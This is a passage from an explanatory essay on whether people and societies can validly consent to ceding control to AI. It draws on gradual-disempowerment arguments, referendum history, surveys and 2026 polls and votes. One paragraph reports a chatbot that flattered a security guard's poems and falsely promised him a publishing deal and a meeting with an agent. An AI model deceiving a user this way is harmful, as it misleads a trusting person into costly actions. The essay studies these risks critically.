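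A person following this advice may look to an observer just like someone who is drifting, but she knows what the steps could lead to and can still turn back. Living together shows how easily a deliberate trial can turn into drifting. The psychologists Galena Rhoades and Scott Stanley study what they call "sliding vs. deciding" into family life, according to Deseret Magazine. The Institute for Family Studies' *Maybe I Do* warns that couples who move in together without clear plans can become entangled before they have committed themselves. It says couples who had already decided to marry are less likely to have this problem. Those couples may differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that deciding first protects them, but it does suggest that a trial period can make it harder to leave.

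### Transformation without an event

Paul's examples of transformation usually happen at a particular time, such as the night of the vampire's bite or the day of a child's birth. In *Expanding transformative experience*, Carel and Kidd (2019) argue that ordinary experiences can also add up to a transformation over a long period. They also think that people don't choose most of the experiences that transform them, such as serious illness or forced migration. Marta's case falls somewhere between a chosen and an unchosen transformation, because she chose each step without ever choosing the overall change.

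Carel and Kidd mention people who lose confidence in their own beliefs and abilities after repeated injustice. Marta could lose hers more gently. If she and her assistant disagree about something small every week, and the assistant nearly always turns out to be right, she has a good reason to defer to it each time. But after some years she may no longer bother to form an opinion. Doctors know when to ask for consent because an operation has a date, but Marta's change would be so gradual that there would be no particular day on which anyone should have asked for hers.

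### How a whole society could drift

Ullmann-Margalit discusses only personal decisions and sets aside those that statesmen and judges make for others. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe something like drifting across a whole society. They start from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people some influence even between elections, since workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

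Suppose AI systems become cheaper and better than people at one job after another. Firms that keep their human staff lose business to rivals that don't, and governments that wait for human officials fall behind those that act faster. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, but it also makes an institution depend a little less on people. A state funded by taxes on automated firms, like one funded by oil, has less reason to keep its citizens skilled and content. These changes can also reinforce one another, for instance if firms enriched by automation lobby for laws that favour more of it. People could lose most of their influence this way without any AI system seizing power or anyone wanting the overall result.

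Marta's town could end up in the same position without voting to. The council buys a system to sort planning applications because builders have started going to the next town, which answers them within a week. The system does well, so the council lets it draft the decisions and doesn't replace planners who retire. Ten years later, the councillors still vote on every application, but nobody at the council could explain why one should be refused.

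The argument assumes that AI systems will become better than people at almost everything that now gives people influence, and that people will not use their remaining influence to protect it. They might protect it, since some institutions already keep people for reasons other than efficiency. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023) gives the example of choosing jurors by lottery, which makes sense because a jury is supposed to be a cross-section of the community. A law could require human planners for a similar reason, though that would be easier for a town than for a country that fears its enemies are automating their armies.

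There is also little evidence about how far such a process has gone. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) look for cases in which people base an important decision on an AI system's answer with little checking, comparison or thought. They call this delegation, though it is closer to ceding control because people barely check the answers. They conclude that nobody yet knows how common it is, since most studies measure what people intend or say they do, not whether they rely on the answers. They also warn that a person who is formally in charge may end up merely approving whatever the system proposes, as the councillors do.

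### Whether a hundred consents make one

Suppose that Marta takes 100 steps and gives valid consent to each. She may seem to have consented to the whole, because it consists only of those steps. And if she prefers her situation after each step to her situation just before it, consistency seems to require her to prefer the final situation to the one she started in.

This reasoning works only if she judges every step by the same values, and some invented numbers show what can happen if she doesn't. Say that each step brings her 4 points of comfort. She hands over trivial decisions first, so by her original values the first step costs her 0.1 points of control, the second 0.2, and so on up to 10 points for the last. Judged by those values, she should stop at about the fortieth step, when she is 78 points better off than at the start. If she takes all 100 steps, the total is

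100 × 4 − (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 10) = 400 − 505 = −105

and she would have done better never to begin.

But suppose each step also makes her care slightly less about control, lowering the weight she gives it by 0.7 percentage points. The fortieth step, which costs 4 points by her original values, now seems to cost 2.9. No later step seems to cost more than about 3.6, so each one looks worth taking when she takes it. At the end, she gives control only 30% of its original weight, so the whole sequence seems to have gained her 400 − 0.3 × 505 = 248.5 points.

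Even if her values never change, agreeing to every step may not show that she prefers the result to where she started, because each step may make refusing the next one worse. She may lose the skills she would need to go back, as the studies of doctors and students suggest. Her surroundings may change too, for example if her bookkeeper retires and her bank closes the local branch because most customers now use assistants. At the sixtieth step, she is choosing between more help and a life in which she can no longer manage, because the life she had at the fifty-ninth is no longer an option. She may well be right to say yes, but that doesn't show that she prefers her new situation to any she was in before.

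If each consent was valid, the company may have done nothing wrong, because each yes permitted that particular step. But consent permits an act as it was described, and "you will no longer be able to go back" was true of the whole sequence, not of any single step. If the company planned the sequence, or had seen where it led other clients, it should have told her. If it knew no more than she did, it has not wronged her so far, but it still can't treat her 100 small permissions as a single large one.

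Adding up the consents of different people is even harder. When the bank closes its branch, the neighbour who never used an assistant loses it too. His loss results from thousands of choices that other people were entitled to make but didn't consult him about.

### Learning along the way

The great advantage of small steps over the contract is that Marta can learn from them, much as Callard's music student learns by listening. By the fiftieth step, she may understand her situation far better than anyone who signs a permanent contract on the first day. Some of the change in her values may also be learning. Perhaps she used to overrate the satisfaction of arguing with her bank, in which case the score of −105 reflects an old mistake.

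Sunstein gives some evidence that cautious steps work well when people don't know what will happen. His chapter, which develops a 1999 article he wrote with Ullmann-Margalit, describes computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Participants had to solve the problems of an imaginary region by, for example, drilling wells or immunising children. Most eventually caused a calamity because they missed the side effects. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps and watched what happened.

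Those participants had an easier task than Marta in one respect, because a failed well did not make them worse at recognising failure. They could also see the results while there was still time to change course. If the effects of deferring take five years to appear and Marta takes a step every month, she will have taken 60 steps before she learns anything from the first. She would do better to take a few steps and then wait. The reply also works only if she can really go back and somebody occasionally compares her life with how it was at the start, not just with how it was last month.

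Sunstein himself points out that individually reasonable steps can add up to disaster. One cigarette or one more evening of gambling does little harm. His remedy is to adopt a rule in advance, such as smoking only after dinner. Marta could decide that the assistant will never choose her home or her doctors. She would sometimes miss a good flat because of the rule, and she might later want to drop it. But she could not drop it without noticing, so she would at least have to recognize that she was making a big decision.

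### When refusing costs a job or a market

So far, Marta has been free to say no at every step. Suppose instead that she works as an accountant, and her employer requires all staff to let an AI system draft the accounts. She can refuse only by giving up her job.

Carel and Kidd discuss a harsher case, in which a patient with heart disease must join a transplant waiting list or die. They call this a "sole choice" and doubt that it is a choice at all. That test of consent seems too strict, because it would also cast doubt on consent to most emergency surgery. The transplant surgeon did not cause the disease and is offering the patient a chance to survive. It matters more who made refusal so bad for the person, and whether they were entitled to. Employers may usually decide how their staff do the work, so the accountant's agreement to use the system is probably valid. But she has not clearly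 agreed to lose the skills that would let her work anywhere else, and her employer had no need to ask for that.

Competition can make refusal costly even if nobody threatens anyone. Imagine that ten firms do all of a town's bookkeeping. A firm that hands its work to an AI system gains 5 and takes 1 from each of the other nine. Whatever the others do, each firm is 5 better off if it adopts the system. Once all ten have adopted it, each has gained 5 and lost 9, so each is

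5 − 9 = −4

compared with where it began. No firm was coerced, and none wanted this outcome. Customers may have gained from cheaper bookkeeping, so the change could still be good for the town overall. But the owners' ten separate decisions are no evidence that they approve of the result. One firm can't prevent it by refusing, and only an agreement or a law that binds all ten could. Between countries, nobody can impose such a law, which is part of why Kulveit and colleagues are worried.

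Pressure can also change how people see the choice. Ullmann-Margalit speculates that opting is so difficult that people sometimes persuade themselves one option is inevitable, and so come to feel much as converts do. A manager who says that AI is coming whatever anyone does may be right about the market, but she also avoids asking whether her firm should adopt it.

### The appearance of choosing

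In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI systems can push people towards drifting or converting while they still appear to be choosing, which Ji calls the *illusion of opting*. For instance, a student might pick the career that an AI system ranks highest. The ranking makes a question about what sort of life she wants look like one about her odds of success, and she may never consider what sort of life she wants.

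Ji's opening example is a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems. A chatbot praised the poems and, over several months, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It told him where in his town to meet the agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. False belief alone explains most of what went wrong. Ji's idea adds more in cases where the system's output contains nothing false, as with the student's ranking. It is also harder to apply there, because parents and teachers influence which careers look possible too, and the student might have chosen the same career without the system.

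Ji treats conversion as a kind of coercion, whereas Ullmann-Margalit's converts feel compelled even if nobody is forcing them. The difference matters because coercion normally invalidates consent, but a strong sense of calling does not.

Ji proposes three remedies. AI systems should disclose what they can't predict and which values their advice assumes. Their designers should allow for users who have few other advisers and would be badly hurt by a mistake. And if the advice turns out badly, companies and institutions should help people return to the options they gave up because of it, which requires keeping a record of the reasons for the advice. Of the three, the last would help most when people cede control by small steps, because it would make going back easier. Ji's argument is conceptual, however, and includes no data on how often people are under the illusion.

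### What people want to hand over, and how it goes

Two other studies from 2026 give some idea of how willing people now are to cede control to AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. For nine tasks, each from a different area of life, they said how much they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. In 15.0% of the 2,601 answers, people wanted it to do the entire task, and in 16.0% they wanted it to do none. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). People trusted an AI agent working alone less than they trusted a human worker or a team of humans and AI.

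These people did not want Marta's contract, although 62% had a positive view of AI in general. But Wheeler and colleagues asked about each task separately, so their survey can't show how people would feel about handing over all nine. They also asked about trust, cost, privacy and fulfilment, but not about what people might lose by refusing. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, even after the researchers adjusted for trust and other factors. This could be because each step makes the next one easier, or because people who like automation are the first to try it.

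When respondents described in their own words how they wanted the AI to work, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule what it did. One person, for example, wanted the AI to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Some of those who didn't mention such a right may have taken it for granted.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can open files, use accounts and carry out long tasks. A language model sorted the posts by what the user cared about and whether the agent had supported or undermined it. The agent had supported what users cared about in 67.7% of posts describing how well it did a task, but in only 29.4% of those describing the work of supervising it.

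Ma and colleagues also read 240 excerpts closely. Some users kept giving the agent access to more things, and one was working on getting it a phone number and a debit card. When the agent failed, users tended to switch to another model or ask less of it, and rarely gave it up. This looks rather like drifting, but 240 excerpts can't show how common it is. The study also counted posts, not people, and anyone who quit may have stopped posting. Other users set firm limits before they started, such as by running the agent on a rented server where it couldn't reach their files.

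The figure for supervision is the most worrying for the small-steps strategy, because delegation turns into ceding control when people stop checking, and checking is the part these users seem to like least. Ma and colleagues found that the burden depended on the kind of check. Users resented an agent that kept interrupting to ask for permission they thought they had already given. They minded much less if they set a limit once, such as one user's rule that "nothing sends without a human", or read a record of the work afterwards. Marta could likewise tell her bank to refuse any sale of her flat without her signature. That would take almost none of her time, but it would protect her only as long as she read what she signed.

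## What referendums on unforeseeable changes show

A referendum is the opposite of drifting, because it puts a big choice to everyone on a particular day. No country has held one on ceding control to AI. But Quebec, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have voted on changes whose consequences nobody could predict, and how they did it gives Marta's town examples to copy or avoid.

| | Quebec, 1995 | United Kingdom, 2016 | New Zealand, 1992–2011 |
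|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | Sovereignty, after offering Canada a partnership | Leaving the European Union (EU) | A new way of electing Parliament |
| What voters heard | Rival forecasts and a published bill | Rival forecasts and a government leaflet for staying | Both campaigns, plus information from a neutral panel |
| How definite the option was | The partnership depended on Canada | Nobody had settled the terms | Parliament had passed the full law before the deciding vote |
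| Majority required | More than half, though this was disputed | None set in law, but everyone assumed more than half | More than half |
| Result | 49.4% yes | 51.9% leave | 53.9% for the new system in 1993 |
| Chance to revisit it | Easy after a no, uncertain after a yes | Possible until exit, then only by applying to rejoin | A review vote in 2011, in which 57.8% kept the system |

### Quebec and the duty to negotiate

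Quebec's 1995 referendum asked whether the province should become sovereign after formally offering Canada a new economic and political partnership. Canada had not agreed to a partnership, so voters who wanted sovereignty only with one could not tell what a yes vote would lead to. Under the Quebec government's bill, the province could have declared independence after a year even if the talks had failed. The no side won by about 54,000 votes out of 4.7 million.

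The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could leave on its own. In 1998 the judges unanimously ruled that it could not, under either Canadian or international law, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Reference re Secession of Quebec*. But they also said that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave in answer to a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate with them. They based this on principles behind the constitution, which the Court's *Reference re Secession of Quebec* lists as federalism, democracy, constitutionalism and the rule of law, and respect for minorities.

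So a yes vote would start negotiations without authorising any particular result, just as a patient who agrees to see a surgeon has not agreed to an operation. This suits an unforeseeable change quite well, because voters don't have to know the terms if they are only permitting others to negotiate them. The weakness is that the court did not require a second vote on whatever the negotiators agreed, and they might have settled on terms that few yes voters would have accepted.

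The court also left "clear" undefined. The annotated draft bill that the Government of Canada published after the ruling calls for a "qualitative evaluation" of the majority and gives no figure. The Clarity Act, which followed in 2000, lets the House of Commons decide before the vote whether the question is clear, and after the vote whether the majority is clear. Quebec's legislature passed its own law the same year, under which 50% plus one vote is enough. If 53% voted yes, each side could point to a statute that supported it. The town could easily avoid this by fixing the figure before anyone votes.

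### Brexit and the undefined option

British voters chose in June 2016 between remaining in the EU and leaving it. Leaving could have meant anything from staying in the single market, as Norway does without being a member, to trading with no agreement at all. An invented example shows why this matters. Of 100 voters, 48 want to remain, 26 want to leave but keep close ties, and 26 want a clean break. Leaving wins by 52 to 48. But suppose that 6 people in each group of leavers would rather remain than leave in the other group's way. Then remaining beats close ties by

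48 + 6 = 54 to 46

and it beats a clean break by the same margin. Nobody knows whether British opinion looked like this, but a majority for an undefined change need not be a majority for any change that can actually happen. The same could be true of the town if its ballot asked only whether AI should play a larger part in running it.

Neither campaign had much reason to discuss what nobody knew. Leave campaigners claimed that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, a figure the UK Statistics Authority called misleading. The Treasury forecast that a vote to leave would cause an immediate recession, which did not happen. Voters therefore heard a lot of false precision and little of the acknowledged ignorance that Villiger thinks can make consent valid.

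Two court cases addressed what the vote had authorised and whether Britain could reverse it. In *Miller*, in January 2017, the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight to three that ministers could not start the exit process without an Act of Parliament, because leaving would remove rights that Parliament had given people. The law that set up the referendum did not specify what should follow a vote to leave, so the result had great political force but did not change the law. Both sides in *Miller* assumed that Britain could not withdraw its notice to leave once it had given it. In December 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Wightman* that Britain could do so without the other members' permission, until a withdrawal agreement took effect or the negotiating period ran out. Part of its reasoning was that a country should not be forced to leave the EU against its will. British voters had therefore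 made the choice two and a half years before the court settled how long Britain had to reverse it.

Once the British government had negotiated terms for leaving the EU, many people wanted a confirmatory vote on them. Their best argument, similar to one from medical ethics, was that people consent to something under a description, and in 2016 the description had been one word, "Leave". Opponents replied that the government had promised to carry out whatever voters decided, and that asking again would treat the first vote as provisional. They also worried that if the EU wanted Britain to stay and expected a second vote, it would have a reason to offer poor terms. In April 2019 the House of Commons rejected a confirmatory vote by 292 to 280.

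The argument from description seems to be the right one for measuring consent, but the complaint about fairness also had merit, because nobody had announced a second vote before the first. A town that announced both from the start would avoid that complaint. The incentives that caused worry would also help the town, since the company wants a yes and would have a reason to improve its terms before the second vote.

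In a YouGov poll in January 2025, 55% of British adults thought the country had been wrong to vote to leave the EU and 30% thought it had been right. This is weaker evidence of mistaken consent than it looks, because only 18% of those who had voted to leave now thought the decision was wrong, and the poll included people who had been too young to vote in 2016 or had not voted. But the poll shows that leaving the EU had not taken away people's ability to disapprove of it. They can also act on that disapproval, though only by persuading every EU member to let Britain rejoin, possibly on worse terms than before.

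### New Zealand's trial by use

New Zealand took a slower approach to changing its voting system. In 1992, after a royal commission recommended reform, voters answered two questions in a non-binding referendum. On the first, about 85% voted to replace the existing system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district won the seat. On the second, 70% chose mixed-member proportional representation (MMP) from four alternatives. Under MMP, each voter has one vote for a local candidate and another for a party, and a party's share of seats roughly matches its share of the party vote.

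Parliament then wrote a complete electoral law that would take effect only if voters preferred MMP to the old system in a binding referendum. In November 1993, they chose MMP by 53.9% to 46.1%. A well-funded campaign against MMP and a much higher turnout caused some of the drop from 85%. The change of question probably contributed too, since it is easier to agree that a system is bad than on a particular replacement.

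After the first MMP election, in 1996, the parties took about two months to form a government, and polls over the next few years often found that more people wanted to abandon the system than keep it. But in 2011, after five elections, 57.8% voted to keep it. If they had rejected it, Parliament would have held another referendum between MMP and the most popular alternative. A review vote in 1998 might well have gone the other way, and it isn't obvious that this would have been a mistake. If a review vote is held too soon, people are still in the middle of the upheaval, but if it is held very late, voters may have forgotten the alternative or never known it. In 2011, nobody under about 36 had ever voted under the old system.

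The 2011 approval still deserves more weight than approval from Marta's fellow clients would, because New Zealanders had just heard a campaign against MMP and could have voted it out. But their case was also the easiest of the three. West Germany had used a similar system since 1949, so in 1993 New Zealanders could have learned from Germans much of what they didn't know. They could also still vote a government out under MMP, even though it changed how they chose one.

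### Second votes, high thresholds and citizens' assemblies

The British and New Zealand cases both support holding two votes, the first on whether to develop a proposal and the second on its full text. The town could also run a trial between the votes, so that residents could see which of their questions can be answered within a few years.

The cases give less support to *supermajorities*, rules that require more than a simple majority to approve a change. A 60% threshold would have blocked both Brexit, which most British people came to think was a mistake, and MMP, which most New Zealand voters later chose to keep. Such a rule favours the status quo whether the proposed change is good or bad.

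That may still be worth doing when only one of the two possible mistakes is permanent. If the town wrongly refuses the company, it can accept later, but if it wrongly accepts, it is stuck. Suppose the company can ask for a vote every year, and each time has a 10% chance of winning. Over 20 years, its chance of winning at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

and once is all it needs. If it had to win two years running, its chance would be about 16%. Real votes are not independent of one another in this way, and a company that kept losing might improve its offer. Still, a permanent change that needs to win only once has a large advantage over opponents who have to win every time.

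Two referendums in British Columbia suggest that majorities can be short-lived. In 2005, 57.7% of voters supported a new electoral system, just short of the 60% required. In 2009, only 39% supported it, though nobody had tried the system in the meantime. Voters might have come to like it, as New Zealanders did with theirs, but the 2005 majority would have been a poor basis for an irreversible change.

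A high threshold can also backfire. If the town has already drifted into having an AI system draft every decision, a 60% rule for any change would keep the system in place even if a smaller majority wanted to take the work back. It would be better to require the higher threshold for giving power away and only a simple majority for taking it back.

British Columbia's proposal came from a *citizens' assembly*, a group of ordinary people, mostly picked at random, who study a question at length and make recommendations. Its 160 members spent most of a year on it. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. The government then published an outline of the law it meant to pass, and in 2018 two thirds of voters agreed to end the ban. Assemblies give a few people time to understand something most voters never will, but they can't consent for everyone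 else, because nobody has authorised them to. Their most useful job before an unforeseeable change might be to write the question and publicly list what nobody can answer. Britain could have avoided a lot of trouble if an assembly had spent the winter of 2015 asking what "leave" meant.

### What people have said about superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably". In the announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers complain that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent".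 More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The statement does not define buy-in or specify which public must agree, by what majority, how to measure agreement, or what should happen if people later change their minds. Buy-in is also a condition only for building superintelligence. The other condition is that the technology be controllable, so meeting both would not give anyone permission to cede control to it.

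The institute published a poll alongside the statement. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the communications firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults. They first read that "superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The firm classed 64% of them as "not bought in" and 16% as "bought in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the 64% consisted of 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would accept it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The second group might therefore agree to superhuman AI one day, but to a system that stayed under human control.

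One item closer to the town's question asked about the possibility that superhuman AI would replace human decision-making, and 65% considered this a good reason not to develop the technology. The figure was 75% among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do and 49% among the lowest scorers. The high scorers were also older and more educated, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap. But if opinion varies this much with what people know, a government can't infer from opinion at one moment what an informed public would accept.

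The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls the results a "clear mandate" for caution. But a mandate comes from a vote, and the respondents only answered questions for a few minutes, knowing that their answers would have no direct effect. Asking a company to hold back may not require a mandate anyway, just as Marta needs less information to refuse the contract than to sign it.

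Later polls had similar results. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by the same firm. In it, 58% opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 61% expected people to keep little or no control over it. The definition and the sample differ from those of 2025, so the two surveys can't show a trend. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) has the best sample, 2,140 adults from a panel chosen by probability methods. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). That is a large majority against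 ceding control in general, though some of these people may still like a particular offer.

AP-NORC also found that 10% of adults had used AI to help decide whom to vote for, or planned to. In a referendum on ceding control to AI, some voters would take advice from the kind of system they were voting on.

Answers about who should decide seem to depend on the choices offered. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties preferred the American public to Silicon Valley billionaires. The poll was conducted for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician who campaigns for AI regulation. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, respondents most favoured international scientific organisations and government regulators. People may want experts to decide and the public to be able to overrule them, but neither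 poll can confirm that.

A few organisers have gone beyond polling. In 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss the future of AI in Europe, and in 2023 Meta had about 1,500 people in four countries deliberate on how chatbots should behave. Unlike poll respondents, these participants had time to learn and argue, but the organisers could ignore their advice.

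### The votes of November 2026

In the American midterm elections, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about the data centres that run AI, and 40 of the results went against the industry (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Several of the Ohio measures were very specific. Conneaut and Defiance banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Wilmington, officials asked residents to rezone four particular parcels of land, and about 80% refused all four (The Highland County Press, *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*).

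Where these measures were binding, they gave local officials a real mandate. Voters knew what they were deciding, mostly had to live with the result themselves, and can reverse it later. But they were deciding about land, water, electricity and noise. A vote for or against a data centre doesn't show whether the voter would be happy to let an AI system manage her pension, or whether she dreads superintelligence.

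The congressional results are harder to interpret. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, calls AI a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, argues that voters backed limits on AI and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

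Some evidence supports her. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people tend to call an issue important when asked about it directly, and in the poll that Gold describes, AI came last of 13 issues. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) judged the day after the election that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) adds that the winning Democrats agreed on little. The evidence from campaign money is also inconclusive. All 11 candidates targeted by one group of AI critics lost, but Gage warns that most were Republicans in a very bad year for their party.

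Trahan's claim to a *specific* mandate is therefore weak, but she hardly needs one. Legislators have ordinary authority to pass a law on AI safety, as they do on food safety, and a later Congress can repeal it. The same victory could not authorise them to hand their own powers to an AI system permanently, because nobody campaigned on that and no later Congress could undo it.

### What would count as a mandate

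A mandate to cede control to AI would need a ballot that named the decisions to be handed over, the system that would make them and its owners, and stated plainly whether anyone could take the decisions back. Someone with nothing to gain from a yes vote should tell voters what is known and what isn't. The government should announce at the start that there will be two votes, with a long trial between them. It should also set the required majorities in advance, with a higher one for handing power over than for reclaiming it. Further votes should follow at fixed dates, late enough for people to have lived with the system through at least one serious failure.

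The review votes are worth holding only if residents can still act on the result, which requires officials who know how to govern and a system that somebody can switch off. Residents who can still do this have delegated their decisions rather than ceded control of them. A government that wanted to cede control permanently would have to omit the review votes, and would lose the protection that worked best in New Zealand. It could try to compensate by requiring large majorities in several votes over a trial lasting many years. That would be far better than the town's single vote, but it would still bind people not yet born. A vote could therefore give a mandate for a handover that later voters can end, but it is hard to see how one could do so for a permanent handover.

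### People outside the border

Even a perfectly run referendum can show consent only from the people who can vote in it. Quebec's Cree held their own referendum in 1995, a few days before the province's vote on independence, and about 96% voted against leaving Canada with Quebec. In 2016, some three million citizens of other EU countries lived in Britain, and most of them could not vote in the Brexit referendum, although it affected their right to stay. A country that let AI systems run its armed forces or its research into more powerful AI could affect everyone on earth, and nearly all of them would have had no vote.

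Governments might answer that everything a large country does affects foreigners. When it raises interest rates, people abroad lose their jobs, and nobody thinks it must ask them first. If everyone affected had a veto, no country could act, and Rae's objection to unanimity would apply on a larger scale.

This answer works for side effects, but less well when the change puts foreigners under someone's power. When one country raises its interest rate, its neighbours can still set their own, but they would lose that kind of independence to an AI system that could defeat their armies or control their supplies. Voters in the country that built the system can't waive other people's claims by voting yes. If a rival will build such a system anyway, that may be a reason to hurry, but the people who would have to live with the result still haven't consented.

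The Canadian judges faced a smaller version of the same problem. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Supreme Court Breaks New Ground*, they thought that a clear majority in Quebec would have to negotiate with representatives of a clear majority in Canada as a whole, which did not give outsiders a simple veto. Under the same rule, a national vote to cede control to AI could at most send a government to negotiate with other countries. But Canada had a constitution and a court to decide who should negotiate, and no comparable body can yet make a country negotiate before it cedes control to a system that would affect everyone else.
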